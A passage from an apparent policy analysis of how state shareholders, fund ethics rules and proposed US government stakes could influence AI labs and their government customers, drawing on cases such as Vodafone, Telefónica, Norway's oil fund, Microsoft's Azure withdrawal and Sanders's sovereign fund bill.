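| Remedy | Where a government used it | Likely effect at a frontier lab |
|---|---|---|
| A committee to oversee sensitive work | Vodafone | Protects classified contracts but not other decisions |
| A matching state stake | Telefónica | Very expensive, and may bring little control |
| Pressure on owners to drop a supplier abroad | T-Mobile and Sprint | Weak without a written promise that someone can check |
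| Technology in return for cutting ties | G42 | Strong with state investors that want chips |

Britain's committee would be the easiest to copy. A lab could let only cleared directors supervise its military work, as American rules on classified contracts already require in some cases. This would keep secrets from a Gulf fund, but the fund could still pressure the lab by refusing to invest more. Vodafone was less exposed to that pressure because it paid for its networks mainly with customers' payments and borrowing.

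Spain needed only 10% of Telefónica to become its largest shareholder, because no one else had more. At the IPO price, 10% of Anthropic was worth about $110 billion, roughly forty times what SEPI, Spain's state holding company, paid for its Telefónica stake. A government that bought ordinary voting shares in Anthropic still couldn't outvote the founders' special share.

The bargain with G42 applies best to AI labs, since many of the sovereign investors in American labs come from countries that also want American chips. Washington could ask MGX or the Qatar Investment Authority to limit its ties to China in return for export licences, without changing its stake in a lab. The Lunate transfer suggests that such a condition should cover everything the same people control. But Britain or Spain could not impose such a condition on a Gulf investor in an American lab, because neither has much control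 over where Nvidia's chips go.

Smaller countries can buy from another lab. Replacing a national phone network takes years, so Britain and Spain had good reason to negotiate conditions that made their operators' owners acceptable. A ministry that distrusts a lab's shareholders can often switch to a rival's model much faster, although the Pentagon allowed itself six months to phase out Claude. The lab therefore has less bargaining power than Vodafone or Telefónica had, and the government has less reason to negotiate conditions with it.

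These disputes are well known, so they can't show how often state shareholders cause trouble. Many state funds own shares in phone companies without government objections. Norway's restraint also shows that a state can own most of a company and still leave a terrible decision to its managers. But Norway's published rules keep ministers out of business decisions, and its parliament can question them about it. Nobody has a similar way to find out what Sheikh Tahnoon asks of the companies MGX invests in.

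## Can investors' ethical rules stop a company from serving a military?

Norway's ministers left Telenor's managers to decide what to do in Myanmar, but Norway's sovereign fund has long had a rule against investing in companies that make certain weapons. Many pension funds and public banks have similar rules. Such a rule can stop a small private company from selling to a military if the company depends on the investor's money. It has much less effect on a large listed company, because other investors will buy the shares.

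### From a pension fund's rule to a start-up's contract

A venture fund mostly invests the money of institutions such as pension funds, insurers and public banks. These backers, known as limited partners, sign an agreement with the firm that manages the fund. An ethical exclusion can pass through that agreement to a company that never signed it:

1. A pension fund or public bank decides not to finance weapons.
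2. It negotiates an exclusion clause in the fund agreement, which restricts the whole fund. Or it accepts a side letter that merely excuses it from paying for investments it objects to, while the other partners go ahead.
3. The managers turn away companies that make the excluded products. When they invest in other companies, they may ask for a promise not to start making such products, or at least for a warning.
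4. One of those companies gets the chance of a defence contract. The managers can ask the limited partners for a waiver, try to sell the shares or press the company to refuse the contract.

Fund agreements are confidential, so a founder may not learn of a fund's ethical limits until the last step. Shares in a private company are hard to sell quickly, and a waiver may need the consent of many partners, so the fund's managers may find it easiest to persuade the company to drop the military contract. If they let the contract go ahead, the limits may still stop them from investing in the company's next round.

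One limited partner can restrict far more money than it supplies. If a public bank commits €30 million to a €150 million fund on condition that the fund avoids weapons, that condition also applies to the other €120 million.

### How Europe's public investors loosened their limits

The European Investment Bank (EIB), owned by the EU's member states, and its subsidiary, the European Investment Fund (EIF), are well placed to set such conditions. According to EUDIS's *Defence Equity Facility*, the EIF takes large early positions in venture funds, which helps attract other investors. A fund manager who rejected the EIF's terms could lose some of those investors too.

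Until 2024, the European Investment Bank (EIB) financed projects with both civilian and military uses only if more than half of their expected revenue came from civilian uses. A project expected to earn 60% of its revenue from selling sensors to armies would have failed this test, even if the sensors were harmless. The EIB also excluded smaller companies active in defence from one of its main credit lines.

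The bank's board dropped the revenue test on 8 May 2024 and agreed to open financing to smaller defence companies, according to Agence Europe's *EIB steps up its support for European security and defence industry*. An applicant now has to show only a credible civilian use. Weapons and ammunition remained excluded, but the EIB and other EU bodies relaxed more of their limits over the next two years:

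| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| Late 2024 | The EIB (2024) approved €1 billion in credit and guarantees for smaller companies in defence supply chains |
| March 2025 | The EIB began to finance purely military equipment and infrastructure, still excluding weapons and ammunition |
| April 2026 | The EIB and EIF let defence-focused funds invest up to a third of their capital in businesses that may be involved in weapons and ammunition |
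| June 2026 | The European Innovation Council, the EU's innovation agency, could fund defence technology for the first time |

Science|Business' *Starting this month, the EU innovation agency can support dual-use and defence* (2026) adds that the agency launched a €100 million scheme for defence start-ups at the same time.

The April 2026 rule is the most relevant to venture funds. Under the EIB Group (2026) policy, a defence-focused fund must put at least two-thirds of its invested capital into businesses without "any activity" in weapons and ammunition. It may invest the rest in businesses with such activity if they are in the EU, Norway, Switzerland, Iceland or Liechtenstein.

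For example, a fund that has invested €90 million can have up to €30 million in weapons businesses. It might already have €28 million in them and another €6 million in a navigation company that then wins a contract to guide missiles. If that contract counts as weapons activity, the fund's total rises to €34 million, or about 38% of its investments. The size of the contract makes no difference, because the fund's whole investment in the company counts toward the limit. The published policy does not cover companies that change their business after the fund invests, so the fund's own agreement has to settle how to treat them.

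The sums are still modest. The Defence Equity Facility, which the EIF runs with EU money, has €175 million for 2024 to 2027. In March 2026 the EIF announced its largest defence commitment so far, €50 million for a Join Capital fund, which would be about 21% of the fund if it reaches its €235 million target.

### What fund managers report

The EIF (2026) surveyed 693 managers of venture and private equity funds in March and April. About 47% considered some form of defence investment, but only 4% included weapons and ammunition, and only 7% expected to include them in the next two years.

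Among the barriers to investing in defence, 39% named limited partners' reservations or restrictions. Only dependence on public-sector demand ranked higher, at 41%. Of the managers who named limited partners, 73% mentioned ethical reservations and 63% mentioned restrictions on the type of defence investment. Roughly one respondent in four therefore reported such restrictions as a major barrier:

**39% × 63% = about 25%**

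This is good evidence that exclusions reach fund managers. It can't show how many start-ups turned down a military contract, because the survey did not ask start-ups. Managers may also blame their backers for their own caution. Some respondents had received money from the EIF, so its rules may be among the restrictions they had in mind.

Private investors' attitudes have changed as well. A study by the consultancy Arthur D. Little (2025) for Invest Europe, the private equity trade body, found that almost a third of limited partners were willing to back purely military technology. The figure was 7% in 2022, WealthBriefing reports. Asset managers that buy listed shares came under pressure from clients and politicians to relax their rules. Some had avoided even Airbus and the engine maker Rolls-Royce, according to Rovnick, Withers and Jessop.

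The change may be slowing. In a 2026 survey by the investment bank Jefferies, reported by IPE, 23% of investors had made their policies more favourable to defence, up from 14% a year earlier. But only 28% were reviewing their policies, down from 38%.

These surveys measure willingness to invest, which can change faster than contracts do. A venture fund typically lasts about ten years, so a clause from 2020 could bind a fund until 2030 unless its partners agree to amend it. A start-up might therefore face a weapons exclusion that the pension fund that requested it would no longer ask for. The company may also have trouble borrowing, because banks have their own exclusion lists, which the NATO Innovation Fund (2025), a venture fund backed by NATO countries, has urged them to shorten.

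### Norway's fund and the sale of Caterpillar

The Government Pension Fund Global, usually called the Oil Fund, is the world's largest sovereign wealth fund. It owns small stakes in more than 7,000 listed companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, which own large parts of the leading AI labs.

Until November 2025 the fund had two kinds of ethical rule. Product rules excluded companies that made tobacco, cannabis or certain weapons, including nuclear weapons. Conduct rules covered serious human rights abuses and, from 2021, sales of weapons to states that used them in serious and systematic violations of the laws of war. An independent Council on Ethics recommended exclusions, and Norges Bank, the central bank, made the decisions and published its reasons.

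Between 2015 and 2025 the bank excluded 88 companies on this advice, according to the Council on Ethics' *The Council’s activities, 2015–2025*. It also revoked 20 exclusions because the grounds for them no longer existed. Some of those companies may have changed their conduct to get back into the fund, but this can't be inferred from the number of revocations, since a company may also sell a division or drop a product for other reasons.

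When the council assessed a company's part in a war, it asked how important its products were to the violations and whether it had adapted them for the conflict. The council also gave credit for attempts to prevent abuse. In August 2025 the fund sold its shares in Caterpillar, the American maker of construction machinery. The council had found that Israeli authorities were using Caterpillar's bulldozers for the "widespread unlawful destruction of Palestinian property" and that the company had done nothing to prevent this, as quoted in The New Arab's *US 'very troubled' by Norway wealth fund's divestment from Caterpillar*.

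The sale had little visible effect on Caterpillar. The fund had owned only about 1.2% of the company, and Caterpillar's shares reached record highs within months, helped by demand for generators to power data centres.

The sale had a bigger effect on relations between Norway and the United States. The State Department said it was "very troubled" and was raising the matter with the Norwegian government. Senator Lindsey Graham suggested imposing tariffs and withdrawing visas. Bloomberg's *Norway’s Leader Defends Wealth Fund in Message to US Senator* (2025) reported that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, texted Graham to explain that the sale was not a political decision. The US government was defending a company by threatening the home country of one of its shareholders, which reverses the usual direction of pressure between a government and a supplier's owners.

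### Why Norway suspended its rules

On 4 November 2025 Norway's parliament voted 85 to 17 to pause new ethical exclusions. Finance Minister Jens Stoltenberg feared that the Caterpillar decision would become a "template" for selling technology shares worth as much as $230 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025). That was about 11% of the $2.1 trillion fund. The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund’s ethics rules to avoid selling Big Tech* (2025) named Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet as the companies at risk because of their work for the Israeli government.

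Cecilie Hellestveit, who resigned from the council in protest, said the technology holdings had never been at risk and that the decision "had no root in reality" (Bloomberg's *Norway Big Tech Holdings Weren’t at Risk, Ex-Ethics Adviser Says* (2025)). The council's tests partly support her, since ordinary cloud storage is further from a violation than a bulldozer that demolishes a house. But Stoltenberg's worry had some basis, because Microsoft had just cut off an Israeli military unit over surveillance. The holdings were also so large that even a small chance of exclusion would matter to a finance minister.

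The interim rules kept the ethical criteria but removed their main sanction, formal exclusion. Under the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament’s Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025), the council tells the bank about problem companies, and the bank can talk to them, vote its shares or sell for investment reasons. The council no longer publishes these warnings, so companies also face less public embarrassment.

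A committee under Svein Gjedrem, a former central bank governor, proposed permanent rules on 15 October 2026. As NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026) sets out, the main changes would be:

- Norges Bank would normally try to influence a company before considering exclusion.
- The council would assess ethical risks but no longer recommend what to do about them.
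- The fund could invest in makers of nuclear weapons based in recognised nuclear states allied with Norway.
- The bank would go on publishing exclusions and the reasons for them.

The nuclear proposal drew most of the anger. *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026) reported that a Green politician called it "completely crazy", while the right-wing Progress Party welcomed a looser approach. Schjerva (2026), in *Belønner vi bølla i det Hvite hus?*, argued that the proposals would in practice largely shield Google, Microsoft, Tesla and other big technology companies from exclusion. The committee kept exclusion as a last resort, but the fund would first have to conclude that talking to a company had failed, which could take years.

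The proposals went out for consultation, and the government will then submit its own proposals to parliament. The interim rules apply until a new framework replaces them. For now, the fund can't exclude any more companies on ethical grounds for their military work.

### Who got Microsoft to cut off an Israeli unit?

On 25 September 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled a set of services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Investors, staff and journalists had all been pressing Microsoft over its work for the Israeli military:

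| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | After staff protests and press reports, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza |
| 1 July | Shareholders filed a proposal on Microsoft's human rights checks |
| 6 August | The Guardian reported that the military was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure |
| 15 August | Microsoft announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling |
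| 25 September | Microsoft announced that it had cut off the unit |
| 5 December | Shareholders voted down the proposal |

The Guardian's report appears to have been the immediate cause. Microsoft opened the formal review nine days later and wrote that its standard terms prohibited the kind of surveillance the newspaper described (Microsoft, 2025). Windows Central's *Moves to block Israeli military from using some Azure cloud* reports that Smith thanked The Guardian for using sources with information that Microsoft could not get because of its privacy commitments to customers.

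Microsoft staff had been protesting for months, and the company had dismissed five of them. By May, the protests hadn't produced a withdrawal, but they had made the subject hard for managers to drop. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) told employees, "I know many of you care about this topic." It is also hard to separate the influence of staff completely from that of the press, since employees can be journalists' sources.

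The evidence for investor influence is weaker. The 59 shareholders who filed the July proposal held just over $80 million in shares, according to *Risky Business* (2025), in which the proposal's supporters made their case to other investors. Microsoft was worth about $3.7 trillion, so they owned roughly 0.002% of it. The filing came five weeks before The Guardian's report and could have made Microsoft's lawyers more attentive, but Microsoft announced no review during those weeks.

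The December vote came too late to have caused the withdrawal, though managers may have wanted to settle the matter before it. According to Microsoft's official count, the proposal on human rights checks received 26.3% of the votes, and another, on data centres in countries with poor human rights records, received 27.5%. GeekWire called this outsized support compared with the other outside proposals. Both proposals failed, but support at that level can still worry a board. They asked only for reports and would not have banned military customers.

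Accounts differ on how Norway's fund, which held about $50 billion of Microsoft shares, voted on the proposal for human rights checks. The journalist Heidi Taksdal Skjeseth (2025) reported that the fund voted against it, while JLens, an investor group that opposed the proposal, wrote that the fund had backed it. JLens may have confused it with the proposal on data centres, which the fund reportedly supported.

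The withdrawal was also narrow. Microsoft stopped providing certain services to one unit but continued its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity. The Guardian reported that the unit had already moved the data and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. Even when a supplier withdraws, the activity its critics object to may continue.

### The Nimbus contract and the right to refuse

Microsoft could withdraw because its terms let it enforce limits on use. Google and Amazon may have less freedom under Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion that they won in 2021 to supply cloud services to the Israeli government, including the military. The full contract isn't public, but when Israel awarded it, a finance ministry lawyer said the terms prevented the companies from shutting down services or refusing to serve particular government bodies. Officials had a boycott campaign in mind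 as one of the risks.

In October 2025, The Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported on leaked finance ministry documents. They reported that Google and Amazon may not suspend or restrict Israel's use of their services, even if that use breaks their usual terms, and would face penalties if they did. The outlets also described a secret signal that would alert Israel if a foreign court ordered either company to hand over Israeli data. Google and Amazon denied evading their legal obligations. Google has also said that ministries using Nimbus must follow its terms of service, and that the contract is not aimed at sensitive military work.

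Both accounts could be partly true if the contract applies Google's terms but limits what Google can do about a breach. Outsiders cannot settle this without the contract's text, but the ministry lawyer's public statement makes it likely that the contract restricts withdrawal in some way.

Such a clause makes it matter when an investor objects. A shareholder who objects before the contract is signed can ask managers not to bid, but acting on a later objection might require the company to break the contract and pay for the breach. At Alphabet, the founders also hold a majority of the votes, so the other shareholders couldn't force a withdrawal even if they all agreed.

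### Where exclusions work and where they fail

Exclusions work best on young private companies with few other sources of money. The formula for leverage, which multiplies the investor's money by the extra cost of replacing it, shows why. Suppose a start-up needs €5 million and its existing venture fund can't invest if it accepts a military contract. Other investors would charge 30% more for the money, in the form of extra shares:

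**€5 million × 30% = €1.5 million**

If the contract would earn the start-up €300,000, the start-up should turn it down. The example is invented, but the amount is realistic, since 60% of the managers in the EIF's survey typically invest less than €5 million in a defence deal. A start-up that expects most of its revenue from armies would take the contract and look for other investors, more and more of whom now allow military work.

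Selling shares in a large listed company takes no cash out of it, and the buyer usually cares less about the ethical issue than the seller did. Enough sales could make it more expensive for the company to raise money, but Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen calculated in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021) that ethical divestment had changed companies' cost of capital too little to affect their investment decisions. Palantir likewise kept working for Israel after Storebrand sold its shares in the company.

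One apparent exception is Textron, an American manufacturer that was on many investors' exclusion lists, including Norway's, and stopped making cluster bombs in 2016. By then, however, more than 100 countries had joined a treaty against these weapons, and Textron blamed the difficulty of getting US approval for exports. Exclusions may have added to the stigma, but the loss of customers probably mattered more.

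Frontier labs are closer to the large listed companies. A lab that raises tens of billions of dollars can usually replace one ethical investor, and anyone can now buy Anthropic's shares. The usual exclusion lists also don't suit the labs' products, because a general AI model is neither a weapon nor ammunition. It has obvious civilian uses, so it would probably pass the EIB's dual-use test even if a military also used it to choose targets. A rule about conduct, like Norway's old one, could cover such a use, but someone would have to find out about it. Anthropic can't see what the Pentagon asks Claude on classified networks, and its shareholders know even less.

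### Should investors have such rules?

The simplest argument for exclusions is that people with compulsory pensions may reasonably object to profiting from weapons their country has promised never to use, whether or not the exclusions change anyone's behaviour. Norway's parliament unanimously accepted this argument in 2021 when it gave avoiding serious ethical violations the same importance as earning returns. Published exclusions also make facts about companies' conduct public, which can help journalists, employees and other shareholders even if selling the shares has no effect.

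Critics reply that elected governments should decide which armies deserve support. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, many Europeans have seen little virtue in denying money to companies that arm Ukraine or defend the EU. Stoltenberg, a former head of NATO, called it a "paradox" that Norway relies on the alliance's nuclear weapons but its state fund can't invest in the companies that make them. A fund that excludes a company also loses the chance to vote or complain as a shareholder. And a state fund's decision can look like foreign policy, as the Norwegian government warned in *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (2026), even if ministers repeatedly deny involvement.

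The critics are most persuasive about blanket bans on weapons, because these do the most damage to small European defence companies with broad public support. A rule against contributing to serious abuses is easier to defend, because it depends on what a company's customer does with the product. But it only works if investors are willing to apply it to their largest holdings. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Norwegian Pension Fund Hits Pause on Responsible Investing* objects that Norway's suspension implied that a large enough company is safe from divestment whatever it does. For a fund that tracks the whole market, the companies most expensive to exclude include governments' main cloud suppliers and the largest investors in AI labs.

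## What changes when the government customer is also a shareholder?

Norway's parliament suspended the ethical rules of the country's wealth fund partly because applying them might have forced the sale of very valuable technology shares. A government that owned part of a lab, bought its models and decided when the lab could release them would face a similar temptation to relax its rules to protect its investment. Three proposals in 2026 would have put the United States in that position. There is no public sign that any of them had led to a shareholding in a frontier lab by early December.

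### OpenAI's offer and Trump's plan

*US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a CNBC report that White House officials had been talking to Sam Altman about donated OpenAI shares for more than a year before the idea became public. According to CTV News, the Financial Times reported a specific version in July 2026, in which each leading American lab would give 5% of its equity to a fund modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. A 5% stake in OpenAI was worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation of $852 billion.

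A week earlier, OpenAI had limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models at the administration's request. Altman had reportedly discussed the shares with President Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He told CNBC that he also discussed the release with Lutnick and Bessent, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after the government gave its approval. The same officials could therefore be considering a gift of shares and a product release in the same few weeks. The talks about shares had begun long before the delay, so the timing doesn't show that one was traded for the other.

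On 5 June, Trump confirmed that he was considering public stakes in AI companies and said he would probably meet the big developers the following week. On 10 June, he predicted that the public would become "very rich", but executives had reportedly not received invitations to a meeting (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Reveals Controversial Plan to Make Americans ‘Very Rich’*).

Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would join OpenAI's scheme, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*. A source told Reuters that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a government stake (PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026)).

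Another obstacle was that a deal would probably need an act of Congress, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, which describes the July talks as very preliminary.

### Senator Sanders's 50% tax

Bernie Sanders's U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would make the transfer of shares compulsory. Companies with more than $200 million in yearly receipts from AI models, data centres, computing equipment or advanced robotics would pay a one-time tax in new shares. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to a public fund, which would then own half of the company. Companies with other lines of business would have to split off their AI operations.

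The fund would also receive a free share for every share a company issued later. Suppose a lab is worth $100 billion, half owned by the fund and half by private investors, and it needs another $10 billion:

| | Before the round | After the round |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the lab | $100bn | $110bn |
| The fund's half | $50bn | $55bn |
| New investors | – | $10bn |
| Earlier private investors | $50bn | $45bn |

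The earlier investors would lose $5 billion because the lab had raised $10 billion. This would be very expensive for labs that depend on repeated funding rounds and for employees paid in stock.

The bill would give the government control as well as money. The president would choose a commission of seven people from lists supplied by congressional leaders. The commission would vote the shares and place representatives on company boards. They would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the expense of profits.

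The tax applies to each class of stock, so it would probably apply to Anthropic's special shares too. The fund would get half the votes of the founders' class and half of everyone else's, so it could block any decision that needs a majority but could not pass one on its own. It would also share the Long-Term Benefit Trust's power to choose directors.

Sanders introduced the bill on 18 June 2026, and the Senate sent it to the Finance Committee the same day. BillTrack50 (2026) lists one sponsor and no later action. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. It will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, though Sanders can reintroduce it.

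### Buyer, regulator, export licensor and owner

The US government already buys AI models, influences their release and controls exports. Those roles can conflict with each other, and owning shares would add more conflicts:

| Roles | What the conflict is |
|---|---|
| Owner and regulator | A wide release can raise the value of the shares, while a safety review may call for delay |
| Owner and export licensor | Foreign sales bring profit, while security may require refusing them |
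| Owner and buyer | The shares gain from high prices, while an agency wants low prices and few restrictions on use |
| Buyer and regulator | An agency can use a security power to get better contract terms, as the Pentagon threatened to do with Anthropic |
| Buyer and export licensor | An agency may want to keep the best model away from foreign customers the lab would like to serve |
| Regulator and export licensor | Officials worried about a model's safeguards may reach for export controls, as they did with Anthropic in June |

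The conflict between owner and buyer is mild when the government's stake is small. If an agency overpays a lab by $100 million, a 5% stake returns at most $5 million to the government. But a government that wants a supplier to survive may choose to pay more. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy about 15% of the rare-earths producer MP Materials. It also promised to buy magnets from the company's new plant for ten years and guaranteed a minimum price for the company's key product. The Pentagon gave low prices less weight than a buyer usually would because it wanted a source outside China.

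In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold in China in return for export licences, so an official who refuses such a licence also turns down revenue. If the government owned shares in a lab, it would face the same conflict of interest whenever the lab sought permission to sell a model abroad.

Ownership matters most for regulation. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out that a stake would give the government a financial reason to help the labs grow. It already has one, though. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21%, a taxable profit of $1 billion brings in $210 million. A 5% stake would add a claim on about $40 million of what is left:

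**5% × ($1,000m − $210m) = $39.5m**

So a small stake would not transform the government's finances. Shares also differ from taxes because a share price reacts at once to a delayed release, and because a stake can favour one company over another, whereas the tax rate is the same for all.

Suppose the government had owned 5% of Anthropic during the company's dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026, when Anthropic was worth $380 billion. A boycott that cut the company's value by $40 billion would have cost the public $2 billion, ten times the maximum value of the Pentagon contract. The Treasury might have objected, but the loss would not have come out of the Pentagon's budget, so Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth might not have cared. If the government had instead owned part of OpenAI, the ban on Claude would have hurt OpenAI's competitor on the same day that the Pentagon made a deal with OpenAI.

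### Intel's passive stock and US Steel's golden share

A government can own a large stake in a company without gaining much control over it. In August 2025 the US government acquired 433 million new Intel shares, or 9.9% of the chipmaker, for $8.9 billion that it had already promised in grants but not yet paid. It got no board seat or special access to information, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It can buy another 5% at $20 a share if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip-manufacturing business.

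These terms make the stake passive, yet the government had considerable influence over Intel for other reasons. Earlier that month, Trump had demanded the resignation of its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, over his ties to Chinese companies. In Trump's account of their meeting, quoted by Fortune (2025), Tan "walked in wanting to keep his job" and ended up giving the country $10 billion. Intel's shares had risen nearly 400% by July 2026, according to Axios, so the investment has been very profitable, though most chip stocks rose too.

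In June 2025 the government also received a golden share in US Steel, a share that lets a government veto certain decisions whatever the size of its stake. The government had made the share a condition of approving the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel, after a CFIUS review. The share pays nothing, but it lets the president appoint a director and veto several decisions, including moving production or jobs abroad, cutting promised investment and closing some plants early. That September, US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. The Wall Street Journal reported that Lutnick told the company Trump would use the golden share to block this, and US Steel dropped the plan.

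| | Claim on profits | Votes and board seats | Vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 9.9% | Votes mostly follow the board; no seat | None |
| US Steel | None | One director | Plant closures, moving jobs abroad and others |
| OpenAI's offer | 5% | No published terms | No published terms |
| Sanders's bill | 50% | Half the votes, with board seats | Can block any majority decision |

A government with a passive stake in a lab has a reason to favour it, while a golden share gives the government power over the lab but no financial reason to raise its profits. A golden share could let a president stop the company from ending a military contract or from selling to a particular country. If the government held such a share in Anthropic, the founders would be unable to refuse the Pentagon's terms, however many votes they held. The size of a government's stake is therefore a poor guide to how much it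 would affect a lab's customers.

### France's stake in Mistral and Britain's funds

France is both a customer and a part-owner of Mistral. Bpifrance, its state investment bank, has owned shares since the lab's first funding round in June 2023. Its stake is presumably smaller than ASML's, since press reports described ASML as Mistral's largest shareholder after the 2025 round. French investment law lets ministers review foreign purchases of companies that develop critical technologies such as AI, so France doesn't need a golden share to block a foreign takeover.

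The French case offers some evidence on how a government's shareholding affects regulation. In November 2023, five months after Bpifrance invested in Mistral, France joined Germany and Italy in favoring codes of conduct over binding EU rules for foundation models, the general-purpose models that Mistral makes. Mistral had also lobbied for lighter rules. But Germany and Italy took the same position without owning any of Mistral, and France wanted a national AI champion whether or not it held shares, so Bpifrance's small stake was probably more a result of that policy than a cause of it.

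Britain has bought into younger companies. The National Security Strategic Investment Fund, set up in 2018, invests in technology that could be useful to the country's security agencies, so it deliberately combines the roles of investor and potential customer. In 2025 the government also created a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million, part of which it can invest in British AI companies. These sums can matter a great deal to a start-up, but the unit's whole budget is less than 2% of what a 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth.

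### Would other governments stop buying?

In an August 2025 filing on its deal with the US government, Intel warned investors that having the government as a large shareholder could harm its business abroad, where it made 76% of its sales, and could expose it to foreign subsidy laws. The warning shows that Intel's lawyers took these possibilities seriously, though it isn't a forecast.

For AI labs, the evidence is mainly a forecast. According to CTV News, Indranil Bandyopadhyay of the research firm Forrester told Reuters that a US stake would lead corporate buyers in Europe and Asia to reconsider whether American labs were neutral. He also expected other countries to demand similar stakes as a condition of access to their markets. No government is publicly known to have dropped an AI supplier because another state bought a minority stake in it.

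Older cases suggest that buyers care more about which state is involved than about state involvement itself. In 2021 American regulators revoked China Telecom's US operating licence, citing the Chinese government's ownership and control of the company. The British government has a golden share in BAE Systems that limits foreign shareholdings and requires a British chief executive. BAE still makes more than 40% of its sales in the United States, much of that to the Pentagon, though its American subsidiary works under special security rules.

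A foreign ministry also has bigger reasons to worry about American AI than a 5% stake. The June 2026 order barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models although the government owned none of the company. Handelsblatt reported in October 2025 that the International Criminal Court was replacing Microsoft's office software after US sanctions on court officials, and Microsoft has no government owner either. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that as Washington gains influence over the labs, openly available models, particularly Chinese ones, become more attractive abroad. A passive stake would add to foreign suspicion without giving Washington much more power. A golden share that covered exports would be a much better reason for foreign customers to choose other suppliers.

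### What MGX and other state investors would gain or lose

Foreign sovereign investors would pay for part of the gift if a lab issued new shares to the US government. Suppose a fund owns 1% of a lab worth $852 billion:

| | Fund's stake afterwards | Loss at the same valuation | Rise in the lab's value needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to the government | 0.95% | $426m | 5.3% |
| 50% to the government | 0.5% | $4.26bn | 100% |

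Giving the government 5% of a lab's shares could pay for itself if it made officials less likely to delay releases. Bandyopadhyay thought a stake taken before an IPO might reduce investors' worries about regulation. If the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation donated some of its existing shares instead, the other shareholders would lose nothing directly. A 50% transfer is very unlikely to pay for itself, because it would have to double the lab's value.

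Abu Dhabi's MGX could also lose some influence. A lab with the US government among its owners would have another reason to follow American foreign policy when choosing customers, even if Abu Dhabi disliked the result. MGX might welcome the stake anyway if it tied Washington more closely to companies in which MGX has invested. If other countries began to demand their own stakes, the UAE would be in a good position to do so, since the labs want its money and data centres.

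### The case for public stakes and the case against

Supporters of a public stake first appeal to fairness. Sanders argues that the labs built their models from humanity's collective knowledge, so the public should own part of the result. Trump and Altman put more weight on letting ordinary people share in the gains. For that purpose, stock has an advantage over a profits tax because a lab can become very valuable years before it earns much taxable profit.

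The payments might disappoint, however. OpenAI's $42.6 billion comes to about $125 for each American, so a fund that paid out 5% a year would give each person around $6. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, promises more than $1,000 a year, which is about what each person would get from a 5% payout on $7 trillion. But Sanders told reporters that the money would come from company dividends, and he acknowledged that many AI companies are not yet profitable.

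The supporters also disagree about what the shares are for. Sanders wants the public to be able to stop harmful developments, so the shares must carry votes. Trump thinks owning a share will make people like AI more, and a passive stake is enough for that. Owning shares could also make voters less willing to support regulation that lowers their value, which is nearly the opposite of what Sanders wants.

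Critics on the right object to both versions. In Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute argues that the government can't neutrally regulate companies it partly owns, since it also "buys from them, taxes them, and investigates them". American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* warns that labs could use their government directors to win contracts or obtain rules that keep out new competitors. It also argues that the fund's representatives on rival boards probably couldn't pursue the same goals without coordinating the companies, although the bill forbids such coordination.

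The worry about favouritism is the most convincing of these, particularly for a voluntary scheme that only OpenAI joins. A stake in every lab would reduce it, but start-ups too small to take part could still suffer. The worry about weaker regulation depends more on the terms. A regulator may hardly notice a 5% stake in the Treasury's accounts, but would find it much harder to ignore millions of households whose shares lost value after each delayed release. Spain's experience is also a reason not to rely on a government's promise to stay passive. The Spanish government bought a stake in Telefónica to balance a Saudi investor, and within a year it was helping to replace the chairman.

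The Financial Express' *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms* describes a proposal by two law professors to tax large companies in stock without giving the government control. This would share the gains more evenly than a donation from one lab and limit the government's power over boards, but officials would still have a financial interest in the companies they regulate. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser quoted by Axios, prefers an ordinary tax. A cash tax would give the public less of the early rise in share prices, but it would give the government no shareholder votes and no reason to prefer one lab to another.

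## Which safeguards keep investors from steering a lab's choice of governments?

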